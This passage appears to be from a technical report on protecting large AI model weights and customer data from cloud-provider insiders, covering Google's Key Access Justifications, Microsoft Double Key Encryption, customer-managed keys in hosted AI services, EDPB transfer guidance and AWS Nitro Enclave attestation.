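| Unclear | CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING | A catch-all for when a fault prevents a more precise code |

The other two codes are "modified" versions of the customer and automated-system codes. Google uses them if, in the past seven days, a Google administrator has reset the organisation's root-access account or Google has used emergency access on something in the same project or folder.

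The reset matters because an insider who took over the customer's most powerful account could log in and act as the customer. Without the modified codes, the insider's requests would look like the customer's own. An insider who waited eight days would get the ordinary code, but by then the customer would probably have noticed that the account had stopped working.

Either Cloud KMS or the outside key manager enforces the policy, depending on which of Google's compliance packages the customer has chosen. Enforcement by the outside key manager protects better against insiders, because Google can't change a policy held there and resetting a Google account gives no access to the key manager. If Cloud KMS enforces the policy, someone who has taken over the root-access account might be able to edit the policy and then use the key.

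The codes come only with Assured Workloads, Google's system of preset compliance controls. Customers using the Japan package can set policies on ordinary software and HSM keys in Cloud KMS. Google Cloud's *EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications* describes a European package that permits only external keys, restricts new resources to EU regions and adds 5 percent to the price.

Two external key managers, Fortanix and Thales, support the reason codes. By default, a new Thales connection is set "to allow all clients and all supported justification reasons" (Thales, *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*). Until the customer edits that policy, the key manager does not refuse requests based on the reason given.

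### A policy for the four volumes

Suppose the developer with the 1.4-terabyte model stores the four volumes in Google Cloud under the European package, keeps the root key in an external key manager, and starts the model at eight each morning.

The policy must allow CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS and GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION, because Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* warns that denying either one makes the service unavailable. The morning's four unwraps would normally carry CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS. If the developer has Google manage a group of identical machines, their unwraps carry GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION instead.

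The developer can deny all five employee codes, at some cost:

- Denying support access costs little. Google says support cases rarely need sensitive customer data, and its frontline support staff can't read that data anyway.
- Denying GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE is more expensive, because it limits Google's ability to recover from outages. A developer with another copy of the weights elsewhere can probably accept this.
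- Denying legal requests stops Google from unwrapping the data keys in response to a court order. The court could still order the developer to do it.
- Denying reviews and production alerts could slow Google down when it investigates malware or an outage that affects the developer.

The modified codes are harder to decide on. A policy that denies them would stop the model from starting for up to a week if the developer loses its administrator's login and Google resets the account, or if Google does emergency work on something else in the same project. But the developer can change the policy in its own key manager once it has confirmed what happened. For a model that starts once a day, denying these codes seems worth the occasional interruption.

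To avoid outages, Google recommends allowing the remaining code, a catch-all named CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING. It can stand for a customer's own access, an automated operation, support that the customer requested, or support that Google started to protect reliability. A policy that allows the catch-all but refuses the specific support codes would therefore give some support staff access whenever a fault prevented Google from generating those specific codes. An insider who could cause such a fault might exploit this. Google does not list legal requests or reviews among the catch-all's uses.

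Google says it works immediately to fix any fault that produces this code. A developer who starts a machine once a day could deny requests that carry the code, and have someone investigate if the eight o'clock start failed. A developer with 2,000 machines would have more reason to follow Google's advice, then check the key manager's log for the code.

The developer can deny the unclear codes only if every service a request uses fully supports Key Access Justifications. Google Cloud's *Supported services* applies this condition even to services that don't store anything under the customer's key. If one service lacks full support, the customer has to allow all three unclear codes or risk outages. Using plain machines and disks is therefore safer for this purpose than adding a long chain of services around them.

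According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, enabling the codes with an outside key manager can take up to 24 hours, and customers shouldn't reject requests in production during that time. So the developer would do better to wait a day, set the policy, and then upload the weights.

### Whether the codes are true

The policy would refuse a support case whether it was genuine or false, because both carry an employee code. An employee who wants to steal the weights would therefore need a request that carries one of the allowed codes, all of which are written by Google's own systems.

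When Google announced the product, Valente (2019), a Google product manager, promised in *Key Access Justifications* that Google would protect the integrity of the controls and the reasons. Valente concluded that Google cannot decrypt stored data without the customer's approval. A new unwrap does need an answer from the outside key manager, but that answer is generated automatically by a policy, based on a code that Google supplied. If the code is false, the customer has approved something other than what happened.

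*Access Sovereignty*, a Google patent application (Jones, Lee and Valente, 2022), describes a method that validates the reason for an access before sending that reason to the external key manager. A patent application doesn't prove that the running product works this way, but Google Cloud says its internal tools evaluate the support ticket or other justification an employee provides. Only Google's legal team can generate a valid justification for a legal request.

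The software that writes the codes also needs protection. Google requires production code to be reviewed and approved before deployment, particularly code that can reach sensitive data, and a central security team monitors exceptions. These measures make it much harder for one employee to have customer codes attached to an unauthorised request, but they help less if the author of a change and its reviewer collude.

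An insider might not have to change the code generator. GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION covers backups and caching, so someone who could redirect a legitimate job's output might get the weights under an accurate code. Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls*, which describes its approval and logging tools, counts a person using an automated path to reach customer data as human access. But Google's systems might not recognise a person behind a corrupted backup job.

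A Google employee could also gain access through ordinary permissions. If a customer grants the employee normal access to a project, Google doesn't treat this as administrative access. The employee's requests would presumably carry the customer code, because they use permissions that the customer granted.

Denney, the technical lead, was fairly open about these limits on the GCP Podcast, where he described several degrees of trust a customer might have in Google. A customer with no trust in Google would isolate its work cryptographically in its own virtual machine. Another might trust the company and its code but not its employees day to day. The reason codes suit the second customer much better, since they depend on Google's code to report the true reasons.

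Public information about outside audits isn't specific enough to settle the question. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* names Ernst & Young and Coalfire as its auditors and includes both Cloud EKM and Key Access Justifications in the scope of their work. This doesn't establish that an auditor compared a sample of codes with what Google's staff and systems had done, which is the test a customer would most want. Customers can request the reports and ask whether an auditor did this.

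Denney also said that Thales had vetted the product through extensive discussions with Google. Thales has a commercial interest in the product's success because it sells a compatible key manager, but its reputation could also suffer if the codes turn out to be false.

As with AWS's external key store, a customer can match the key manager's log against the machines the customer started. Google's log is less useful for this because Google records each reason only after the operation has finished, too late to stop the access. An insider who controls the systems involved might also falsify both the reason code and the log entry.

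### Approvals for individual employees

Google also sells Access Approval, which lets a customer approve or refuse individual access requests from Google staff. The customer can sign each approval with a key in its own external key manager. Buffaloe, the product manager, said on the podcast that this rules out spoofed approvals. Signing should prevent someone from forging the customer's consent to a declared request, but it doesn't stop an undeclared one, because a request with a customer code needs no approval.

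Google runs Access Approval and can override it in an emergency, when it sees an urgent threat to its services or to customers' data. An external key manager is harder to override. If the policy denies the emergency code and nobody at Google has kept a data key, Google's engineers can't unwrap one without the customer's equipment, even when they believe they have a good reason.

### What the codes leave out

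Key Access Justifications governs only what Google calls the transition from data at rest to data in use. In the developer's case, it covers the four unwraps at eight o'clock. An insider who later reads the running model's memory makes no new request to the key manager, so there is no justification code to refuse.

Thales says on its product page that the data key, which first encrypted the data, exists in Google "only ephemerally", but for a running machine that could be a long time. There is a similar confusion in Google's white paper on external keys, which claims that a rogue employee can never access the encryption keys because the provider doesn't have them. Chuvakin and Lee (2021) repeat this claim approvingly in *Whitepaper*, but it is true only of the root key, not the data keys.

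Google also exempts three features of its virtual machines and disks from the codes: Local SSDs, automatic restart, and operations on machine images.

As on AWS, customers can't supply the keys for Local SSDs, which are the disks inside the server. Reason codes therefore can't protect a copy of the weights stored there.

This causes a practical problem with large models. Of the GPU machines Google Cloud lists, only the A4 can hold 1.4 terabytes of weights in one machine's GPU memory, with 1,440 gigabytes across eight chips. Google automatically adds 12,000 GiB of Local SSD to each A4, enough for nine copies of the model. The European package doesn't allow machines with Local SSDs, because the customer's key can't encrypt those disks. The developer therefore can't run the model on an A4 under that package unless Google makes an exception. The model would fit on two A4X or A4X Max machines,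 but those also come with Local SSDs.

Automatic restart brings a machine back after its host fails. Google doesn't explain whether a restart sends the key manager a request without a dependable reason or sends no new request at all. In the second case, which is worse, an insider who could trigger a restart might get the volumes attached to another host without the policy being applied. A developer who starts the model by hand each morning can turn this feature off and lose little.

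A machine image stores a machine's configuration and the contents of its disks, so creating one can produce another copy of the weights. Even if the developer avoids making images, an insider with the power to make one still can, and because of the exemption, the customer can't rely on a reason code to detect it.

Google also has software inside the rented machine. The operating-system images it supplies include scripts and background programs, called the guest environment, which Google acknowledges can read unencrypted data. Updates may install by default, depending on the machine's settings. An insider who could corrupt an update might be able to make the machine send out the weights without using the root key again. Customers can build their own images and permit only those.

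The European package narrows some of these openings. It turns off certain diagnostic features that might expose memory after a fault, disables suspending a machine because the saved memory couldn't be encrypted with the customer's key, and blocks the interfaces that return screenshots and serial-port output. It doesn't require confidential computing, which customers can add as a separate restriction. Without confidential computing, the package relies on Google's own design to keep a host administrator from accessing a machine's memory.

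### Where this leaves each insider

This arrangement restricts support and service engineers more than any that can't tell staff access from a customer's. When an engineer follows Google's procedures, the request carries an employee code, and the key manager refuses it. To get the data keys unwrapped, the engineer would have to act through a customer's account, interfere with an automated job, or benefit from the catch-all code, all of which are harder than opening a false support case.

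What a key-service operator can do depends on where the policy is enforced. With an outside key manager, the operator cannot copy the root key or edit the list of allowed reason codes. An operator who can alter the software, however, might attach an allowed code to a request. Retaining a data key released for a genuine request would be harder to notice. If Cloud KMS holds the key and enforces the policy, the same software controls the code, the check and the use of the key.

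The storage insider still gets encrypted volumes and wrapped data keys. An accomplice in support can no longer help by opening a case, but one who controls a backup system might be able to help.

The justification codes do not restrict the host administrator, because they apply only until the weights become readable. Local SSDs add a second copy on the host, encrypted with keys that Google manages. The data-centre technician likewise finds no root key in the building, and the GPUs there are the same as before.

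## Encryption before upload, and customer keys in hosted AI services

AWS's external key store and Google's reason codes let a customer refuse to unwrap a data key, but whenever the customer agrees, the provider receives that key. A customer can avoid this by encrypting files on its own computers and uploading only the ciphertext. The provider then can't read the files, but it can do little with them except store them. Microsoft sells this arrangement for Office documents. Companies that host AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also accept customers' keys, but their machines have to process a prompt unencrypted to answer it.

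### Double Key Encryption

Microsoft's Double Key Encryption (DKE) uses one key in Azure and another in a key service that the customer runs on its own premises or in a cloud. Microsoft gives these steps for encrypting a document:

1. Word or another Office program signs the user in through Microsoft Entra and downloads the Azure public key, which it keeps for 30 days by default.
2. The program downloads the other public key from the customer's key service.
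3. It uses the customer's public key to encrypt the part of the document's metadata that controls access to the content.
4. It encrypts the result again with the Azure public key.

That metadata presumably includes D, the data key for the document's content. DKE encrypts D with the customer's key, C, and then with the Azure key, A, so the stored document carries A(C(D)). Azure can remove only the outer layer, which leaves C(D). The customer's key service removes the remaining layer, and the Office program decrypts the document on the user's computer. AWS's external key store uses the opposite order, C(A(D)), where A is AWS's key, so AWS removes the last layer and gets D.

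A Microsoft insider who copied the document and could use the Azure key would still need the customer's key. But the key service appears to rely on Entra to identify users, so an insider who obtained a valid login for one of the customer's employees might get the last layer of encryption removed. Running the key service on an Azure machine also carries the same risk as running AWS's proxy on an AWS machine.

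Microsoft also writes the Office program, which handles the plaintext. In older versions of Office, Microsoft 365 services could access a DKE document while a user had it open, unless the customer had turned off the features that analyse content. Microsoft says the latest versions prevent this. A corrupted Office update could presumably restore that access.

Customers can keep DKE documents in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file stores, but they lose search, web editing, Microsoft's eDiscovery tools for legal teams, and any mail filter that needs to see inside an attachment, including malware checks. Losing malware checks weakens security, because the encryption that stops Microsoft's staff from reading an attachment also stops its scanner. Microsoft suggests DKE only for the most sensitive data, about 5 percent of what a typical organisation has.

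### Copilot and encrypted documents

According to Microsoft, the Copilot assistant and its agents can't access DKE documents, and a user who has such a document open can't use Copilot in that program.

Microsoft's services can decrypt documents that use its ordinary label encryption, so Copilot can show a user text from such a document if the user has permission to copy from it. The person who encrypted the document always has that permission. A company can add a policy telling Copilot to leave out anything with a "Confidential" label, but the policy depends on software applying it correctly. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a fault in this kind of policy that customers first reported on January 21, 2026.

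A similar fault couldn't give Copilot the text of a stored DKE document, because the service has no way to decrypt it. The block on open documents is weaker, because an open document is in plaintext on the user's computer and the block depends on the Office software to keep the text from Copilot.

### Encrypting model weights before upload

DKE is for office files, but a developer can do the same for model weights with ordinary encryption software. For the 1.4-terabyte model, the developer would generate four data keys on its own machines, encrypt four 350-gigabyte files, and upload them to S3. AWS may encrypt the files again under its own keys, but removing that layer exposes only the developer's ciphertext.

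This protects better against insiders than any external key manager does, and it needs no proxy, so an outage at the developer's office cannot stop AWS from serving the files. The developer must keep the four keys safe, because nobody else has a copy.

The difficulty is running the model. A developer who owns enough GPUs can download the files to them in about 19 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, which is a reasonable wait. But a developer who rents GPUs loses the extra protection once the data keys reach the rented machine.

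### Keys in hosted AI services

A developer who rents a machine from AWS can choose the serving software and shut the machine down, but the customer of a hosted AI service can't do either. The provider runs the model and usually owns it too, so the customer never has the base model's weights. The customer wants to protect its own data and perhaps a fine-tuned model, which is a version of the provider's model trained further on the customer's files.

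The main services let the customer's key cover some of this while it is in storage:

| Service | Stored data the key can cover | Data outside the key | Effect of disabling the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI | Training files, disks of training machines, model files, some conversations | Job names and other metadata, anything in memory | Google takes the customer's model out of service |
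| Amazon Bedrock | Fine-tuned and imported models, document collections | Anything left on AWS's default key | Bedrock can't access the stored model |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT Enterprise and API) | Stored customer content | Content and data keys in memory | OpenAI loses access within about an hour |
| Anthropic (Claude Enterprise and Claude Platform) | Stored messages, files, chats and projects | Older data, caches, audit logs, telemetry | Anthropic loses access within about an hour |

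Google's coverage is the broadest for training. Google Cloud's *CMEK* lists imported datasets, the code and temporary files on training machines, evaluation results, and the files of a deployed model as covered, but excludes "any in-memory data". Google automatically removes a deployed model when the customer disables the key, whereas a model on a rented AWS machine can keep running after the key is disabled. Customers can also keep the root key in an external key manager. If that key becomes unavailable, Google rejects requests for the data, and its platform can take up to 10 minutes to recover after the key returns.

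Google lists customer-key support in its fine-tuning pipelines only for two older language models, BERT and T5, and for image generation on GPUs. It excludes tuning on TPUs, its own AI chips. Google's Live API keeps session data from conversations for up to 24 hours, and its Interactions API keeps it for up to 7 days. Both use Google's own key unless the customer has created a "serving profile" that names another.

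AWS stores customers' fine-tuned models on Bedrock. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains that a customer that uses its own key gives Bedrock a grant, a standing permission to generate and unwrap data keys for as long as the model is in use. The same arrangement applies to models that customers train elsewhere and import. Bedrock doesn't keep training files after the job ends, but a fine-tuned model can repeat parts of them in its answers, so an insider who could send it prompts might recover some training text without a key. AWS advises customers to remove confidential data before training.

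Customers who connect Bedrock to their own documents have more keys to set. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a guide for people taking an AWS exam, retrieval sessions and the temporary data from importing documents each have their own key setting. The searchable index uses a key that AWS owns unless the customer names another, and nobody can change that key once the index exists. A customer could easily protect the original documents but overlook the searchable copy.

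Customers who use OpenAI's bring-your-own-key product keep the root key in their own account with AWS, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, or in an external key manager behind that account, instead of importing it into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI generates the data keys and asks the customer's key service to wrap and unwrap them. OpenAI's insiders therefore can't copy the root key, and the cloud company that holds it doesn't necessarily have the conversations. This separation is weaker if OpenAI stores the conversations with the same cloud company.

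Anthropic's arrangement is similar. In *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Anthropic warns that a key protects only data written after it takes effect, and that the customer can't later remove or replace it. An earlier version of the guide listed data the key doesn't cover, including caches, data kept for less than 24 hours, audit logs and anything in the Workbench, a tool for testing prompts. Anthropic can also preserve some data outside the customer's key.

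Microsoft Foundry, Azure's service for hosted models, offers Claude models, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as their data processor. A key setting in Azure may therefore not cover what Anthropic stores, so it helps to check who handles the data before relying on that setting.

### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose an employee of a company with its own key returns to a week-old conversation in ChatGPT Enterprise and asks another question. Based on OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, the process is roughly this:

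1. The new question reaches OpenAI in a form its servers can read.
2. OpenAI fetches the stored conversation and its wrapped data key.
3. If the data key isn't already in OpenAI's memory, OpenAI has the company's key service unwrap it.
4. OpenAI decrypts the conversation and gives it to the model with the new question.
5. OpenAI encrypts the new messages before storing them.

The model needs the conversation in plaintext at step 4, so the company can't withhold it and still get an answer. The new question and the answer are also in plaintext on OpenAI's servers, and the company's key isn't used until OpenAI stores them.

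OpenAI keeps data keys in memory for up to an hour to avoid calling the key service at every step, and it tells customers to expect far fewer key requests than messages. A developer who attaches four volumes a day can look for a fifth unwrap in the log, but a company using ChatGPT can't count reads this way. An insider who read a conversation while its data key was in memory would leave no new entry in the company's log.

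The FAQ gives two figures for how long OpenAI encrypts with the same data key, 24 hours and about 60 minutes. If the 24-hour figure is right, a stolen data key could open a day of a company's stored content, rather than the single hour OpenAI cites as a benefit of frequent rotation.

Training works much the same way. Fireworks, a company that hosts fine-tuning, says it stores data keys only in wrapped form and holds each unwrapped key briefly in memory during a job. That limits what an insider with access to storage can get, but the training software still has to read the customer's files.

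### Keeping less data

A customer can also ask the provider not to store conversations. This protects old conversations better than a key does, because it leaves nothing for an insider to decrypt later. Anthropic offers such an arrangement, called zero data retention, but it normally keeps data for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so that it can look for misuse across many requests.

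Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example when automated systems flag possible harm. These restrictions are sensible, but they only limit who may use Anthropic's access, which is weaker protection than Anthropic having no access.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative developed with more than 100 customers. The monitoring data is kept in the customer's own cloud storage and can be encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems check the data for misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. No Anthropic employee has to read a conversation. But the automated systems still need the data in plaintext, so someone who could alter those systems might be able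 to copy the data.

### Whose insiders

Different companies' employees can operate the same model. AWS operates the machines that process prompts on Bedrock, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, which customers also reach through an AWS account. A bank that moves from Claude on Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS goes from trusting AWS's staff with its prompts to trusting mainly Anthropic's.

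Anthropic has a different concern on Bedrock, because AWS runs the machines that hold Claude's weights. The bank's key does not protect those weights. Anthropic is in the same position as the developer with the 1.4-terabyte model, except that AWS also runs the serving software.

The five insiders compare as follows, taking the hosted service's own staff and those of any cloud it rents from together:

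| Insider | File encrypted before upload | Hosted AI service with a customer's key |
|---|---|---|
| Storage insider | Gets ciphertext that the provider can't decrypt | Gets ciphertext and wrapped data keys, but may find copies outside the customer's key |
| Key-service operator | Has no key to use, if the customer keeps its keys elsewhere | May be able to have the root key used, but needs the stored data as well |
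| Support or service engineer | Can't make the storage service decrypt the file | May be able to act as a service with permission to unwrap data keys |
| Host administrator | Gets nothing readable while the file is only in storage | May be able to read prompts, answers and weights in memory |
| Data-centre technician | Can take a disk of ciphertext | May be able to tap the server that is answering prompts |

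### The European Data Protection Board's test

European privacy regulators make a similar distinction between storing data and using it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, set it out in guidance on sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA). The guidance followed Schrems II, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on such transfers.

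The EDPB was worried about foreign governments rather than dishonest employees, but both can obtain only what the provider can access. EDPB (2021) gives the example of US companies, which section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act may require to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, and possibly the encryption keys.

The guidance works through a series of cases. Use Case 1 covers backups and other storage for which the provider doesn't need readable data. The EDPB accepts encryption as effective protection there if six conditions hold:

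1. The customer encrypts the data strongly before sending it, and verifies who will receive it.
2. The method is up to date and can withstand the resources of the foreign government.
3. It is strong enough for as long as the data must stay secret.
4. Well-maintained software with no known vulnerabilities carries it out correctly, and someone has verified this, for example through certification.
5. The customer manages the keys reliably, from generation to revocation.
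6. Only the customer controls the keys, or a body it trusts in the EEA or in a country with equivalent protection.

A European company can meet all six conditions by encrypting its files before upload and keeping the keys in its own office. DKE can also meet them if the company runs its key service in a suitable place. An imported key fails the sixth condition because AWS has a copy. An external key store does better on the sixth, since the root key stays outside AWS. But it fails the first because the data reaches AWS's machines in plaintext and AWS encrypts it there.

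Use Case 6 covers cloud services that need readable data to do their work, in countries where the government's powers of access go too far in practice. The EDPB said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for this case. A hosted AI service fits this description whenever prompts contain personal data and the country's laws give the government such powers.

The EDPB's reasoning applies to hosted AI with a customer's key almost as much as without one, because Use Case 6 depends on the provider's need for readable data, wherever the keys are. The EDPB also says that encryption in storage and transit isn't enough "if the data importer is in possession of the cryptographic keys". OpenAI never possesses the customer's root key, so a vendor might argue that this condition isn't met, but OpenAI does possess unwrapped data keys.

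### Objections to the test

Industry groups objected to the November 2020 draft. The Asia Cloud Computing Association complained of "extreme encryption requirements" in its *comments to the European Data Protection Board (“EDPB”) on Recommendations 01/2020* (2020), arguing that they would add cost and even increase security risks. An article on LexBlog, a site that publishes law firms' writing, called the standards excessively high and objected to the requirements that encryption be implemented flawlessly and, in some cases, that only the exporter hold the keys.

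Members of the association had an obvious interest in looser rules, but its concern about security risks was reasonable. Customers who keep their own keys can lose them, and DKE disables malware checks that many companies need. The demand for a flawless implementation was also unrealistic. The final version requires correct implementation and no known vulnerabilities, a standard that good encryption software can meet. The objection to sole control of the keys is less convincing, because a provider that holds a usable key can decrypt the data whatever the contract says.

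The EDPB kept most of the draft, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Data transfers* (2021) found no material difference in the final version. One of the main changes, according to SCL's *EDPB holds 50th plenary session* (2021), was more emphasis on how foreign authorities behave in practice. Under Use Case 6, a service that needs readable data may therefore still be acceptable if the problematic law doesn't in practice apply to the transfer, although the provider's staff can read as much as before.

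In the final version of *Recommendations 01/2020*, dated June 18, 2021, the EDPB left open the possibility that new technology would let a provider do the same work without access to readable data.

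## Keys released only to approved code: AWS Nitro Enclaves with AWS KMS

European regulators left open the possibility that a provider could one day process data it can't read. Attested key release, which gives a data key only to approved code, is one attempt at this, and AWS offers it through Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer splits off from a rented machine, called the parent. It has no permanent storage and no remote login, so an administrator of the parent can't simply log in and look at the data.

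### From attestation to data key

The developer first encrypts the weights on its own computers with a data key from AWS KMS, then uploads the encrypted file and the wrapped data key to S3. To open the file in an enclave:

1. The enclave obtains an attestation document signed by AWS's Nitro system. The document contains a public key from the enclave and a set of measurements, which are hashes that identify its code and configuration.
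2. The enclave sends AWS KMS the wrapped data key and the document. It also needs ordinary AWS credentials.
3. AWS KMS checks that the signature is valid, that the document is at most five minutes old, and that the measurements match the root key's policy.
4. AWS KMS unwraps the data key and AWS says it then encrypts the result with the public key from the document.
5. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights.

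The enclave's traffic passes through the parent machine, so without the encryption in step 4, the parent's administrator might be able to read the data key on its way to the enclave.

A policy can check several measurements, which AWS numbers as "platform configuration registers", or PCRs:

| Measurement | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole enclave image |
| PCR1 | The kernel and the startup process |
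| PCR3 | The AWS role assigned to the parent machine |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image |

### A short key policy

Suppose the developer writes a policy statement with these four parts, using the format in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Allow | The statement grants a permission |
| Principal | The role "model-server" | Only software using this role gets the permission |
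| Action | kms:Decrypt | The role may have data keys unwrapped |
| Condition | PCR0 equals the approved image's hash | The request must come with a valid attestation document for that image |

If one of the developer's engineers takes on the model-server role and sends the same request from a laptop, AWS KMS refuses it because there is no attestation document. If the engineer adds a line to the serving program that copies the weights elsewhere, the new image has a different hash, and AWS KMS refuses that request too. It would also refuse a request from EBS, so the developer has to encrypt the file without relying on EBS.

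The statement only grants a permission, so it doesn't restrict anyone who can decrypt under another statement. The default policy for a new root key contains a statement that lets the account's administrators give any role full use of the key, including decryption without attestation. The developer therefore has to remove or narrow that statement as well as add the new one. The enclave also can't keep out people who administer the key, because they can change its policy and give themselves further permissions, as AWS's *Default key policy* warns.

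Every software update changes PCR0, so someone has to edit the policy each time. The developer can avoid this by having the policy check PCR8 instead, so that it accepts any image signed with the developer's certificate. Whoever holds the signing key then decides which code can get the weights.

### What Trail of Bits found

The security firm Trail of Bits analysed this arrangement in August 2026 in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, which begins with an attacker who can watch the enclave's traffic and alter files stored outside it. This attacker can't read the data key because KMS encrypts its reply to the enclave's public key. An attestation document isn't tied to one request, so the attacker could reuse it until it expires, but only the enclave could read the replies.

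The developer also has to prevent an attacker from swapping one wrapped data key for another. Each data key should therefore have an encryption context, a label that AWS KMS binds to it just as it binds an EBS volume's identifier. The enclave image should also include the root key's full identifier, and the software should check that AWS KMS used that key. Otherwise the attacker might get the enclave to rely on an unprotected root key.

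A more capable attacker can change the traffic as well as read it. Public-key encryption keeps a reply secret but doesn't prove who wrote it, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a message with it. The enclave might therefore accept a data key that the attacker chose. If it encrypted a fine-tuned model with that key and saved it, the attacker could read the model.

Trail of Bits considers these problems "basically unsolvable without a secure communication channel". The enclave therefore has to open its own connection to AWS KMS rather than rely on the parent's, using TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary websites. Its image also needs a short list of trusted certificate authorities, ideally only Amazon's. Trail of Bits considers that these measures prevent the threat from someone who controls the traffic.

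Trail of Bits also found vulnerabilities in one of Amazon's toolkits for connecting enclaves to AWS KMS. It says a parent machine could use them to exploit an enclave, and recommends other libraries. Attestation wouldn't detect these vulnerabilities, because the flawed toolkit would be part of the approved image.

### When AWS is the adversary

A secure connection protects the data key only up to the point where it ends. Trail of Bits thinks this is "most likely" outside the HSM, and AWS confirms this in its documentation, saying that TLS connections end on an AWS KMS host.

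Trail of Bits also thinks AWS KMS probably encrypts its reply with the enclave's public key outside the HSM. The evidence for this is weaker, because AWS's security policy for the HSM suggests that the HSM may do this encryption itself, as it probably does for EBS data keys.

An insider who could change the host's software would be more dangerous. The HSM's published inputs for decryption don't include an attestation document, so the host, rather than the HSM, appears to check the measurements against the policy. Someone who controlled the host might be able to skip that check. Trail of Bits says only that AWS insiders "may theoretically constitute an active attacker threat" and that customers should allow for the possibility. AWS's approval rules for the host's software make such an attack harder.

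Insiders might also get around the policy by having it replaced. A developer can write a policy that forbids everyone, including the developer, from changing it. But AWS tells customers who can no longer manage a key to contact AWS Support to regain access, so AWS must have some way to override a policy. Trail of Bits doesn't know how AWS authenticates these requests, and thinks AWS probably doesn't check whether the key protects an enclave.

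An answer on AWS's support forum, in *Unable to delete the KMS Customer managed keys*, describes some of the checks. AWS staff confirm that the key is inaccessible, and use a one-time code and a call to the phone number on the account. Wittig (2024), in *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, argues that a customer's own administrator with broad enough rights could misuse this procedure. He suggests limiting who can change the account's contact details, and thinks AWS shouldn't be able to reset key policies at all. Removing that ability would be safer for a key that protects an enclave, but a company that locked itself out by mistake would lose its data permanently.

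The reset matters most to a developer who wants to prove to its own customers that its staff can't read their prompts. Those customers could verify the enclave's code, but they would also need to know that the key policy hadn't changed since they last checked it. Trail of Bits suggests a public record of policy changes, but knows of none that outsiders can verify.

### Who the enclave keeps out

AWS supplies the hypervisor that isolates the enclave, signs the attestation document, and runs the key service that checks it. An insider who could corrupt the hypervisor might be able to read the enclave's memory directly, or have AWS's system sign measurements for code that wasn't running, and in either case the developer would still receive a valid document.

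AWS presents enclaves mainly as a way to protect sensitive data from customers' "own users and applications", not from AWS staff. The developer doesn't need an enclave to keep out AWS's host administrators if, as AWS says, its staff can't read the memory of any customer's machine. If that claim is wrong, an attestation document signed by AWS is weak evidence that the enclave is any safer.

The arrangement is much more useful against the developer's own administrators and against outsiders who steal their credentials. For many AI companies, these people are probably more likely to steal the weights than a group of AWS employees is. An attacker who took over an engineer's account could download the encrypted weights but couldn't get the data key without also changing the key policy or getting malicious code approved.

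An AWS support engineer who could act as EBS or S3 can no longer get the data key unwrapped that way, because neither service can produce the attestation document. With a CloudHSM key store or an external key manager that unwraps keys for EBS, the same engineer's requests would look like ordinary ones.

### GPU and Trainium machines

An enclave isolates only part of a machine, but to serve the 1.4-terabyte model, the developer needs attestation for the whole GPU machine. AWS made this available for EC2, its service for rented machines, including those with GPUs and other AI chips (AWS, 2025). Until then, a customer could set up a machine that the customer's own administrators couldn't enter, but couldn't verify that a particular machine was set up that way.

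The developer builds an "attestable" machine image, which comes with a hash of all its contents. NitroTPM, a virtual security chip, records measurements as the machine starts. AWS KMS can then compare the measurements with the key policy and encrypt its reply to a public key in the attestation document, as it does for an enclave.

In July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed the P5 and P6 families of Nvidia machines among those that support this, along with Trn2 and Trn2u, which use AWS's own Trainium2 chips. It didn't list the older P4 and Trn1 machines, or Trn3. The P7 wasn't on sale yet, so a developer would have to check whether AWS has since added it.

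On a supported machine, the developer could put the serving software in an attestable image and encrypt the four weight files before uploading them. At startup, the machine would send AWS KMS four wrapped data keys with an attestation document, use the unwrapped keys to decrypt the files, and load the weights onto the GPUs. None of the developer's engineers would need to log in.

This protection has two limits that matter for weights. First, the measurements describe the machine as it started. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, a lasting change to the software alters the measurements only after a restart, so an attacker who broke into the running machine could leave them unchanged. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing all interactive access, making the storage read-only and adding a firewall inside the machine. Second, the approved image has to contain an operating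 system, GPU drivers and the serving software, any of which could have a flaw.

The second is that the evidence doesn't appear to come from the GPU. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes measurements of software, drivers and the boot process, but no signed statement from the GPU about its identity or security settings. AWS KMS can therefore check which driver the image contains, but not whether the GPU encrypts its connection to the processor. A technician with a device on that connection would be as likely to capture the weights as before.

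Attestation for whole machines can thus keep a large model's weights from the developer's own staff while the model runs, which is the enclave's main benefit. But it doesn't give the developer independent evidence about AWS's host administrators or technicians.

### Adding an external key store

A developer who does not trust the AWS KMS hosts could keep the root key in an external key store. AWS says that key policies work the same way for external keys, so the attestation condition should still apply. AWS KMS would check the attestation document, and the customer's key manager would then remove the outer layer of encryption from the data key.

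The customer's proxy can't repeat the attestation check, because AWS's protocol has no attestation fields. If an insider got AWS KMS to skip the check, the request to the proxy could look exactly like a genuine one.

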